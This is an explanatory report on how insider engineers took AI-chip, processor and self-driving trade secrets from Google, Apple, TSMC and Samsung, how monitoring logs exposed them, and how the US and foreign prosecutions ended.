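# How insiders took AI, chip and self-driving secrets, and how their prosecutions ended

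## The laws and the cases compared

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Source code, chip designs and factory process recipes can all qualify. A patent gives its holder a monopoly for a fixed term in return for publishing the invention, whereas a trade secret has no fixed term but lasts only as long as the information stays secret. The engineers who work with it every day can quickly end that secrecy. An engineer with authorised access to such material is an insider. Exfiltration means moving the material out of the employer's control without permission.

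Since 2016, prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea have charged engineers with taking AI, chip and self-driving secrets from Google, Apple, TSMC, Samsung and other firms, mostly while leaving for a rival or a start-up. American prosecutors brought their cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes, theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) and economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831).

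### What counts as a trade secret

The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret the same way for both crimes. The definition covers nearly any kind of business, scientific or engineering information, in any form, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, gives jurors there a three-part test. The information must actually be secret, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it, and its value must come from the secrecy.

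Until 2016 the statute referred to what "the public" knew, rather than what "other people who could profit" knew. The public knows very little about chip design, so something familiar to every specialist might still have passed as a secret. Congress changed the text to match the civil law of most states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains, so the test now takes into account what competitors in the field already know.

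Security measures can be reasonable without being perfect, and the government does not have to prove that the secret never leaked. Courts have accepted confidentiality agreements, locked rooms, document labels and need-to-know access. In a case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, an appeals court thought a jury could find a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on visitors' photographs sufficient. This is why indictments in these cases describe the victim's security at length. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) of Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer, records that Apple had cleared only about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees to know about its self-driving project, and that about 2,700 could open one or more of the project's databases.

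An employee's own skills and talents are not trade secrets, however valuable they are, and anyone may lawfully reverse-engineer a product or work out the same idea independently. Facts that an employee has merely memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the definition, but the Justice Department's manual acknowledges that such cases are hard to prove without some tangible sign of copying. Where the evidence is unclear, the manual suggests, a company may do better to sue first and return to prosecutors if it finds more. A compilation of public facts can also qualify if somebody has combined them in a novel way. The definition leaves much to dispute in AI, where so much work is published. Lawyers for Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, told the jury that the files he copied did not meet it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*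 (2026).

### Theft and espionage side by side

Unlike a theft charge, an espionage charge requires evidence that the defendant intended or knew that the taking would benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. The elements compared below come from the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* and *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, and the penalties come from the Congressional Research Service.

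| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving the secret without authorisation | The same |
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| Harm to the owner | Defendant must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
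| Link to commerce | Secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine, individual | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |
| Maximum fine, organisation | The greatest of $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | The greatest of $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss |

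The espionage charge therefore adds one requirement to the theft charge and drops three. In a case about a large technology company, the three dropped requirements seldom seem hard to prove. Google's chips are plainly connected to interstate commerce, and an engineer who takes their design to a competitor would almost certainly expect Google to be harmed. In practice, the difference between the two charges is the foreign beneficiary.

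A foreign instrumentality is an entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A company does not qualify just because it has a Chinese address. An engineer who takes drawings to a privately owned Chinese carmaker, with no thought of helping the state, has committed theft at most.

Neither crime requires anyone to have gained or lost anything. Both depend on the defendant's state of mind, and courts have disagreed about how much the defendant must have known. The Justice Department's view is that the defendant need only have known the information was proprietary, meaning that it belonged to someone else who had an exclusive right to it. Some judges have also required the defendant to have known that the information had the general attributes of a trade secret.

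Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime, but prosecutors do not have to prove that the material was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was. Each of the six counts against Wang alleges both theft and attempted theft.

The prison terms are maximums, and judges rarely impose sentences close to them just because the statute allows it. A convicted defendant must also pay restitution to the victim, and the government can confiscate property that came from the crime or was used to commit it.

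### What DLP and audit logs record

Proof that an insider took secrets usually comes from the employer's own computers. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive files leaving the company's systems, for example in an upload to a personal cloud account, and flags or blocks the transfer as it happens. Audit logs record who opened, copied, moved or uploaded which files, and when. They are more useful afterwards, when an investigator has a suspect and wants to reconstruct months of activity.

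Google used a data loss prevention system to monitor and log certain transfers into and out of its network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Ding. It separately logged employees' activity on the network, including uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. The company also combined office-badge records, login IP addresses and two-factor authentication logs in one database, which automated tools and human analysts checked for suspicious activity. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

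These records have gaps. DLP software catches only the kinds of transfer it is set up to catch, and a log is of no use until somebody reads it. Apple's staff reviewed the access logs for its self-driving databases in May 2018, some weeks after Wang had left. Photographing a screen transfers no file, although opening the document may still leave a log entry. CNN (2019) reported that Jizhong Chen, another Apple engineer, allegedly got around the company's network monitoring this way.

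### How a US case runs

A federal case often starts with a complaint, a sworn statement in which an FBI agent sets out enough evidence to justify an arrest. Agents can prepare one quickly, which helps when a suspect is about to leave the country. Prosecutors filed the complaint against Chen on 22 January 2019, according to Fortune (2019), and *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019) reports that he was arrested one day before he was due to fly to China.

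Prosecutors normally need an indictment to move a felony case forward. This is a formal charge approved by a grand jury of citizens who hear only the government's side. Prosecutors can later seek a superseding indictment with more charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Ding contained four counts of theft and none of espionage. The superseding indictment, eleven months later, had fourteen counts, charging each of seven categories of material once as theft and once as espionage.

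Most of the bargaining is over the plea, in which a defendant can admit some charges in return for prosecutors dropping the others. The remaining charges may reflect little of the original case's scale. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, faced 33 counts and pleaded guilty to one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Prosecutors dismissed the other 32 but still told the judge about the wider downloading at sentencing.

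A jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026 after an 11-day trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. After a conviction, the defence can ask for a judgment of acquittal, a ruling by the judge that no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. Ding won a partial one in August 2026, when the judge set aside the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions standing, as Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

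At sentencing, the judge calculates the range recommended by the US Sentencing Guidelines but may depart from it. For theft, that range depends largely on the loss amount, a dollar figure for the actual or intended harm. An appeal may follow. The whole process can take years. FBI agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang, also of Apple, in July 2018, and Zhang pleaded guilty in August 2022 and was sentenced in February 2024 (林, 2026, *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案*).

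### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from eight cases, six of them American. Prosecutors in Taiwan and South Korea brought the other two under national laws with heavier penalties for strategically important technology. The Taiwanese case concerns TSMC, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. In the South Korean case, former Samsung engineers allegedly took memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT).

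| Defendant | Employer | Technology | Year of alleged taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Google | Self-driving cars | 2016 |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple | Circuit board for a self-driving car | 2018 |
| Jizhong Chen | Apple | Self-driving car hardware | By January 2019 |
| Weibao Wang | Apple | Self-driving source code and planning software | 2016 and 2018 |
| Linwei Ding | Google | AI chips and the software that runs them in data centres | 2022–2023 |
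| Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi | Google and two unnamed technology companies | Processor security and cryptography | 2023 |
| TSMC 2-nanometre group | TSMC | Manufacturing process for 2-nanometre chips | 2023–2025 |
| Samsung-to-CXMT group | Samsung | Manufacturing process for DRAM memory chips | From 2016 |

The intended destinations varied. Levandowski admitted that he meant to use a stolen file to benefit himself and Uber, an American company. Zhang was leaving for XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Chen had applied to an autonomous-car company in China, and Wang had accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese one. Ding founded a start-up in Shanghai while still working for Google. Prosecutors allege that the Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, who is married to Samaneh Ghandali, moved files to Iran and onto devices from one another's employers.

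Three of the American cases remain allegations. Chen pleaded not guilty, and the case was still pending in February 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*. Wang flew to China in 2018 and has never answered the charges in court. A grand jury indicted the Ghandalis and Khosravi in February 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* notes that the law presumes all three innocent. Levandowski and Zhang admitted theft. Ding's theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October 2026.

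### What the sample leaves out

The table includes only thefts that were noticed, reported and then charged. Nobody knows how many were left out at each stage, so the cases cannot show how common such theft is or whether it is growing. They probably also make insiders look clumsier than they are, because the table omits those who hid their thefts well.

Many disputes that employers notice stay in the civil courts. 9to5Mac reported on a former Apple engineer named Liu who admitted downloading confidential files when leaving in 2024. Apple sued, and the suit ended after Liu returned the material and paid damages. A much larger case began in July 2026, when Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees. By August, Apple was alleging that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade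 Secrets*. That is more people than in all six American prosecutions combined, though these are only Apple's claims. OpenAI has since countersued, and Apple denies its accusations.

Prosecutors choose among the cases that reach them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Economic Espionage* policy states that the 1996 act was not meant to criminalize every theft that a company could sue over. Under the policy, prosecutors should weigh the scope of the crime, including any sign of a foreign government's involvement, the economic injury, the type of secret, how well a civil suit would work and the deterrent value of a prosecution. An espionage charge needs approval from the head of the department's National Security Division.

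Five of the six American cases in the table have a link to China or Iran, but a policy that counts foreign involvement in favour of prosecution would tend to produce such a list even if engineers leaving for American rivals took just as much. All six cases also came from one federal district, Northern California, and all involve Google or Apple. It is unclear how an employer in Texas or a prosecutor in Boston would have handled the same facts.

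## How the material was taken

In all six American cases, the engineers used their own logins to copy files that their jobs entitled them to open. Most gathered the material on a work computer, then transferred it to a personal account, a second computer or a hard drive. There is usually good evidence of the first step because it happened on company systems, but evidence of what happened next often depends on whether investigators obtained the personal device or account.

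### A personal cloud account

Ding's method is the best documented because his is the only one of the six cases to have gone to trial. According to The Wire China, he took copious notes from his first day at Google and kept them in the Apple Notes app on a company MacBook. For work, he copied text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website, into the same app. Prosecutors told the jury that he copied Google documents this way over 18 months ending in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

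The notes on Ding's company laptop first left the company's control on 21 May 2022, when he converted 129 of them to PDF files and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal account. He uploaded more in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600, according to The Wire China, including 55 documents that prosecutors considered trade secrets. He uploaded a second batch of alleged secrets in 2023, around the time he was starting a company in China, and made the last of these uploads on 2 May. In the superseding indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the method helped him avoid immediate detection.

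Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember what he had worked on. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even reopened the notes after uploading them.

A later review of Google's logs of Ding's network activity showed the uploads, and the files were still in the account when the FBI searched it in January 2024. In his last days at Google, Ding deleted thousands of the exported PDFs from his work laptop and emptied the trash folder, but the laptop's logs recorded the deletions.

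In December 2023, while in China, he uploaded 66 files to a different personal account, and this was the upload that Google noticed. That month he also downloaded the earlier files from the cloud to his laptop. Prosecutors treated the download as another instance of the crime, but the judge, Vince Chhabria, was doubtful. At a hearing covered in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, he suggested that each upload could count as a separate theft because it contained different information, whereas the download only moved stolen information to a new medium. On that view, the taking was over by the spring of 2023, which later mattered a good deal to the espionage charges.

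Law360 reported that Chhabria eventually called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That fairly describes how Ding went about it, though it is odd given how many pages he took.

### How many documents Ding took

Published figures for the Ding case range from 66 to 14,000, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Uploads alleged in the first indictment, March 2024 |
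| More than 1,000 files | Uploads alleged in the superseding indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | All uploads between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to prosecutors |
| 4,374 screenshots | Images within those 14,000 pages |
| 105 documents | Documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
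| 112 alleged secrets | The defence's count after the trial |
| 66 files | Uploads to the second account, December 2023 |

The first two figures are minimums, so they are consistent with the total of 1,255 documents reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the verdict, it said Ding had stolen "more than two thousand pages" containing trade secrets. These must be the 2,425 pages, but readers could easily mistake them for everything he took. If those pages make up the 105 documents, as seems likely, prosecutors treated about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages as containing trade secrets.

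In its report on the opening of the trial, Bloomberg Government wrote that Ding transferred over 14,000 *files*. This looks like a plain error, because the figure in other accounts is 14,000 pages. Coincidentally, 14,000 files is the number usually given for Levandowski.

According to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued in March 2026 that the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven, which would leave 15 that it had. The defence may have reached 112 by adding the 105 documents to the seven categories that prosecutors sorted them into.

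### From a work laptop to a personal one

Google's self-driving team kept its engineering files on a server called SVN and its presentations and spreadsheets on Google Drive. Levandowski took material from both. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, he downloaded about 14,000 files from SVN on 11 December 2015 and moved them from his Google laptop to his personal one three days later. The files included circuit-board schematics for the team's custom lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to measure distance. When it charged him, the department said that other files in the case contained instructions for installing and testing the sensors.

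In its sentencing announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice said Levandowski had admitted downloading thousands of files in 2016 as he prepared to leave, but the indictment dates the large server download to December 2015.

According to KQED, Levandowski's lawyer argued that he had downloaded the files as an authorised employee and never took them to Uber or any other company. Being authorised to download the files was no defence to keeping them. He later admitted taking one file for his own and Uber's benefit, a tracking sheet called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015".

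In the last days of April 2018, Xiaolang Zhang downloaded large amounts of material from the confidential databases of Apple's self-driving project. He then sent it to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, Apple's feature for passing files wirelessly between nearby devices. In *Criminal Complaint*, Proudfoot (2018), the FBI agent on the case, compared Zhang's logged activity with his usual level. Zhang generated 581 rows of activity in one database on 28 April, against 610 in the whole previous month. In another he generated 3,390 rows over two days, more than twice as many as in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. Proudfoot called the overall increase exponential, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018) said only that activity had increased "notably".

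The event log on Zhang's wife's laptop recorded the AirDrop transfers to it on 29 and 30 April. Apple's investigators found the entries after Zhang voluntarily handed over the laptop. He told Apple that he had taken the files because he was interested in the technology and wanted to study the data on his own. He later told the FBI that he had to return his work laptop and wanted to keep access to the files.

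Most reports give the volume as 24 gigabytes. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022), for example, says Zhang transferred 24 GB of "highly problematic" data. The figure seems to have been calculated as 60% of 40 GB, using two numbers from the complaint. Apple's staff found a folder of about 40 GB on the laptop, and its forensic team judged about 60% of the data on the laptop to be "highly problematic". Because the percentage applied to the whole laptop, not to that folder, and Apple had not finished its evaluation, the 24 GB is best read as a rough estimate.

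### Personal drives

Prosecutors said Jizhong Chen admitted backing up some 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics, to a personal hard drive (Bloomberg, 2019). If he backed up his whole work computer, the number of files is weak evidence of which ones he wanted. Chen was one of about 1,200 core employees on Apple's self-driving project (SiliconANGLE, 2019), so his computer would have held a lot of sensitive material for his job.

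Weibao Wang's alleged theft was probably the most complete. When agents searched his home in June 2018, they found material from Apple's project, including its entire source code, on a personal desktop computer and a personal external drive. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment how the files got there, but they gave a date for each of the six items charged. Wang allegedly took the source code in August 2016, five months after joining Apple, and the other five items in April 2018, around his departure. Those five included the software that plans the car's movements, as well as descriptions of its hardware.

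The source code that agents found was the version from around the time Wang left, not from August 2016, which suggests that he copied it more than once. One of the counts, for software that handles tracking, is dated about 18 April, two days after his last day at Apple. The indictment contains no explanation for this, but the date is approximate and may come from the files themselves.

Chenguang Gong's case, which is outside the main group and concerns designs for sensor chips, follows the same pattern over a longer period. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* alleges that Gong copied more than 3,600 files to three personal storage devices on 16 days in March and April 2023. Zhang's downloads took one weekend and the following Monday.

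### Messaging channels and photographed screens

The Ghandali sisters and Khosravi allegedly shared files through a third-party communications platform. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to channels labeled with the defendants' first names, and her sister Soroor, then also at Google, sent files to the same channels. The files were then allegedly copied to personal devices, to Khosravi's work computer at a different technology company, and later to Soroor's work device at another.

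Prosecutors say the method changed in August 2023, after Google detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity and cut off her access. She and Khosravi still had Google files on their personal devices. Over the following months they allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential material from Google and Khosravi's employer. One night in December, before the couple left for Iran, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen with her phone. While they were in Iran, the pictures were opened on a personal device associated with her.

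Photographs are a poor way to copy documents, because each one captures a single screenful and has to be taken by hand. Prosecutors treat the photographs as an effort at concealment, which would be easier to argue if the couple could still have sent the files as they had before. They perhaps could have done so with material from Khosravi's employer. But Samaneh Ghandali had already lost her access to Google's material, and the couple were photographing copies they already held.

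Like the Ghandalis, Chen allegedly took photographs as well as files. On 11 January 2019 a colleague saw him using a wide-angle lens inside the secure workspace of Apple's self-driving team. Laursen (2019), in *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets*, wrote that investigators found about a hundred photographs from inside an Apple building on his hard drive.

### Carrying hardware out

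Only Zhang is known to have taken equipment. He admitted removing two circuit boards and a Linux server from Apple's hardware lab, and said he had thought they might help him in a new job within the company. When Apple's investigators questioned him, he offered to return them. He left the campus and returned in less than an hour with the boards, the server and his wife's laptop.

Zhang said he had taken the boards and the server before his paternity leave began. In the complaint, Proudfoot described footage from at least four weeks later, on the evening of Saturday 28 April, when Zhang visited the project's labs while on leave and came out with a keyboard, some cables and a large box. Proudfoot did not say what was in the box. News reports tend to merge the two episodes. Hearing, for instance, wrote that security cameras had captured the theft of the boards and the server.

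Prosecutors based their only charge on a 25-page PDF of circuit board schematics, not on the hardware. They could show the PDF was confidential because it had a confidentiality notice printed on it and only certain people could open it.

### The routes compared

The rows for Chen, Wang, the Ghandalis and Khosravi contain allegations only, and some details in the other rows also come from charging papers.

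| Route | Who | Volume | When | Main trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes app to personal cloud account | Ding | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | May 2022 to May 2023 | Google's activity logs; files still in the account |
| Internal server to work laptop to personal laptop | Levandowski | About 14,000 files | December 2015 | Download and transfer each dated to the day |
| AirDrop to a spouse's laptop | Zhang | A folder of about 40 GB | April 2018 | Database logs at Apple; event log on the laptop |
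| Personal hard drive | Chen | About 2,000 files | By January 2019 | Files on the drive |
| Personal desktop and external drive | Wang | Entire source code and five other items | August 2016 and April 2018 | Database access logs; files on both devices |
| Messaging channels | Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali | Hundreds of files | By August 2023 | Google's security systems; copies on other devices |
| Photographed screens | Samaneh Ghandali and Khosravi | Hundreds of screens | From August 2023 | Photographs opened on a personal device in Iran |
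| Photographs in the workplace | Chen | About 100 | By January 2019 | A colleague's report; pictures on the drive |
| Carried out by hand | Zhang | Two circuit boards and a server | Before April 2018 | Zhang's admission and the returned items |

The cases are hard to rank by volume because a file can be a one-line script or a complete chip design, and 14,000 files from an engineering server may include thousands that nobody would pay for. Wang's single item, the entire source code, could easily be worth more to a competitor than everything else in the table.

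None of the methods in the table required special equipment or much skill. The insiders used a notes app, cloud storage, a chat service, an external drive and a phone. Some of these tools were products of the companies that lost the secrets. Zhang took Apple's files with an Apple feature, and Ding put Google's files on Google Drive. Engineers use these tools all day for legitimate reasons, so an employer would learn very little from finding one on a work machine.

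Most of the defendants already had access to the material through their jobs. Apple had given Zhang "core employee" status, so he could use the project's databases without making a separate request. In Ding's case, prosecutors alleged that only employees whose work related to Google's secrets could see them. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, Bloomberg Government reported. Samaneh Ghandali was the exception, since she did not work for Khosravi's employer, but she allegedly photographed its secrets on a screen that he was entitled to use.

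### Much copied, little charged

In most of these cases, the charges cover only a small part of what the engineer took. Zhang's wife's laptop held tens of gigabytes, but the charge rested on one file. Levandowski's guilty plea covered one document out of thousands, and that document came from Google Drive, not from the server. Ding's 105 documents are the largest set, and his lawyers accused the prosecution of overreaching.

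Prosecutors are selective because they must prove that each alleged secret meets the legal definition, and a schematic with a confidentiality notice on every page is a safer choice than a folder nobody has fully read. The headline volumes therefore cover everything an engineer copied, whether or not a court found it to be secret, so a count of "stolen trade secrets" based on press releases will be far too high.

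The public record also contains little about what happened to the files after they reached the engineer's own devices. Zhang denied passing the data on. In Wang's case, prosecutors allege that most of the files were last opened after he had moved to his new employer, which is suggestive but does not show that the company received anything. The clearest allegation that secrets reached another firm's equipment concerns the Ghandalis and Khosravi. The firms in that case were the defendants' other American employers, and prosecutors do not accuse those employers of wanting the secrets.

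In August 2023 Ding uploaded a product video from his work computer to his personal account and made it visible to anyone with the link. Three days later an executive at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme he was applying to, watched it. According to The Wire China, prosecutors alleged that Ding had not developed the product and had recorded himself explaining technology Google had built.

### No case about model weights

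None of the eight cases is about stolen weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. There appears to be no public prosecution of an insider for taking them, though they are an obvious target because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it.

The seven categories in Ding's superseding indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice all concern the hardware and software that AI models run on: Google's AI chips (TPUs), its systems built around graphics processors (GPUs), a custom network card, and the software that makes these work together. The Ghandali, TSMC and Samsung cases mainly concern chips. Wang's case comes closest to involving trained models, because self-driving software usually contains them and a copy of the whole project might have included some, but the charges list source code, designs and descriptions of hardware.

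This is weak evidence that weights are safe. Four of the six American cases date from 2015 to 2019, before large language models were worth much. Fewer employees may have access to weights than to design documents, and the files for a large model can be far bigger than anything in these cases, so a theft of weights might look quite different. Outsiders might also steal them, and those thefts would not appear among prosecutions of insiders.

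It is also not clear that these engineers would have wanted them. Ding's job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the AI models that ran in Google's data centres, as well as about the chips and software. He was trying to found a company that would sell a system for making thousands of chips work as one computer, and for that he needed the design documents.

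## What insiders did before they left

Levandowski, Zhang, Wang and Ding were all arranging their next venture while they still worked for Google or Apple. Their employers could see little of this because most of it happened on private phones, in other companies' offices or abroad. The table shows the four cases on one timeline, counted back from the day each engineer gave notice. The entries for Wang are allegations.

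| Time before notice | Engineer | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | Ding | August 2020 | Starts talking to a recruiter in China |
| 20 months | Wang | August 2016 | Takes the project's source code |
| 19 months | Ding | 21 May 2022 | Makes the first uploads |
| 18 months | Ding | 13 June 2022 | Starts receiving emails about a senior job at a Beijing start-up |
| 14 months | Ding | 29 October 2022 | Travels to China for five months |
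| 8 months | Ding | 2 May 2023 | Uploads the last of the alleged secrets |
| 7 months | Ding | 30 May 2023 | Applies to a start-up programme as head of his own company |
| 4 months | Wang | 22 November 2017 | Signs an offer from another self-driving firm |
| 1–4 months | Levandowski | Autumn 2015 | Discusses his planned start-up with Uber |
| 7 weeks | Levandowski | 11 December 2015 | Downloads about 14,000 files |
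| 1 month | Ding | 24 November 2023 | Pitches to investors in Beijing |
| 4 weeks | Zhang | 1 April 2018 | Begins paternity leave, part of it in China |
| 12 days | Ding | 14 December 2023 | Books a one-way ticket to Beijing |
| 2 days | Zhang | 28 April 2018 | Downloads files and visits Apple's labs |
| 11–15 days after notice | Wang | 14–18 April 2018 | Takes four more items |

Zhang and Levandowski copied files before resigning, so a review that began when they resigned had to cover their earlier activity. Wang gave 13 days' notice and allegedly did much of his copying during that period, when Apple could have been monitoring him.

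### Undisclosed jobs

Google's employment agreement barred outside work directly related to its business, and Ding did not tell the company about either of his Chinese ventures. By early 2022, a recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success, according to The Wire China. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a start-up looking for a chief technology officer. Ding made his first uploads that month, about three weeks before Yuan began emailing about the offer. The offered salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares.

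That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's Moma site. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When asked about confidentiality, he said the rules covered documents but not knowledge once a person had left the job. He stayed at Google for another 16 months.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he had founded it by 30 May, when he applied to the MiraclePlus programme, but The Wire China dates its incorporation to October. He named a Google vice-president as a referee on the application. The vice-president had never met him, and prosecutors said that Ding controlled the Gmail address he gave for the referee. After MiraclePlus asked for a call with the referee, Ding downloaded a voice changer to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took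 place.

A secret second job can get an engineer sacked but is not a crime, as Ding's lawyer told the jury. Ding's second job did, however, help prosecutors show a motive. When Judge Chhabria refused him a new trial in June 2026, he cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

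According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Wang signed his offer letter more than four months before resigning, and did not name his new employer in his resignation email or exit interview. Prosecutors do not accuse him of taking anything during those four months. Many people keep a new job to themselves until they leave, and some never tell their old employer where they are going.

Levandowski was planning a company before he left Google, and there is no good evidence that he had already accepted a job at Uber. KQED reported that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, testified that he wooed Levandowski in 2015. By that autumn the two sides were discussing whether Uber would invest in his start-up or buy it, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Fortune's *Ex-Uber Engineer Levandowski Charged by U.S. in Waymo Case* (2019) reports that he formed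 the company days before he quit, but the Department of Justice said he formed it within months after he left. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that an engineer named Ho took confidential files before resigning from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory chip maker, in October 2015. Ho started at UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, the next month.

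### The borrowed badge

Prosecutors alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at his Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. Google's investigators saw the scans on surveillance footage, and the employee told them Ding had asked for the favour.

The trial confirmed this. The Wire China reported that the employee was Ding's intern and that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money. She also testified that people at Google often swiped badges for one another after the company introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023. A badge swiped by someone else would therefore have been a poor sign of theft, since most of the absent employees presumably wanted to stay at home.

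On 8 December, the day of the last scan, a Google investigator interviewed Ding by video at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Ding denied that he had another job or was looking for one, although he had pitched his company on stage in Beijing two weeks earlier.

### Family reasons, leave and flights

Zhang was on paternity leave from 1 to 28 April 2018 and took his family to China for part of it. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to move back to China and be closer to his mother, who was in poor health. Later in the meeting he said he planned to work for XPeng.

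Zhang's mother may have been ill, as he said. Reports of the case, such as JURIST's *Former Apple engineer pleads guilty to stealing self-driving car trade secrets*, usually mention her illness just before his new job, which makes it sound like a cover story. But Proudfoot, the FBI agent, did not dispute the illness in the complaint, and Zhang told Apple that he planned to move his family to Guangzhou, where XPeng has its headquarters. He could have had both a sick mother and a job offer in China.

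Flight bookings were even less useful as a warning. Of the four, only Ding is known to have booked a flight before resigning, and Google did not know about it. Zhang bought a round-trip ticket in July, two months after leaving Apple. Wang bought a one-way ticket in late June, hours after agents searched his home.

### CERT's research on timing

Researchers in the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University used a database of American court cases to study when insiders steal. In one set of 48 intellectual property thefts, more than half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving.

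Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, measured the gap between an insider's last known theft and departure. They had 93 cases of intellectual property theft, but only 26 had the right sequence of events and dates accurate to within a day. They fitted a geometric distribution to those 26 gaps, which treats the last theft as equally likely to fall on each successive day counting back from departure, provided it has not fallen already. The fitted daily chance was about 2.05%, so the chance that the last theft falls within *d* days of departure is:

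1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*

This comes to about 46% for 30 days, 71% for 60 days and 93% for 130 days. Moore and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from the curve and reported about 70% for 60 days.

That number should be treated with caution because the curve fitted the data poorly, and a statistical test showed a significant difference between them (p = 0.017). Moore and colleagues acknowledged this and called the results preliminary, but argued that the curve gave a suitably cautious estimate of how long the review should be. A two-month review period would include a theft in about 70% of cases, though they say in their summary that such a review could catch about 70% of thieves. A reviewer would still have to recognise the theft among ordinary work, a problem they left for later research.

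A CERT researcher also gave a different version of the figure to WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, saying that 70% of internal data theft happens within 30 days of an employee *announcing* a departure. That window is half as long as the published one and has a different starting point.

Databases of this kind probably exaggerate how often insiders take files just before leaving. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, criticised an earlier study of insider attacks for covering only those that somebody had noticed. Downloading thousands of files in the final week leaves an obvious spike in the logs, but an engineer who copies a few pages a month for years may never be noticed, and so never enter the database.

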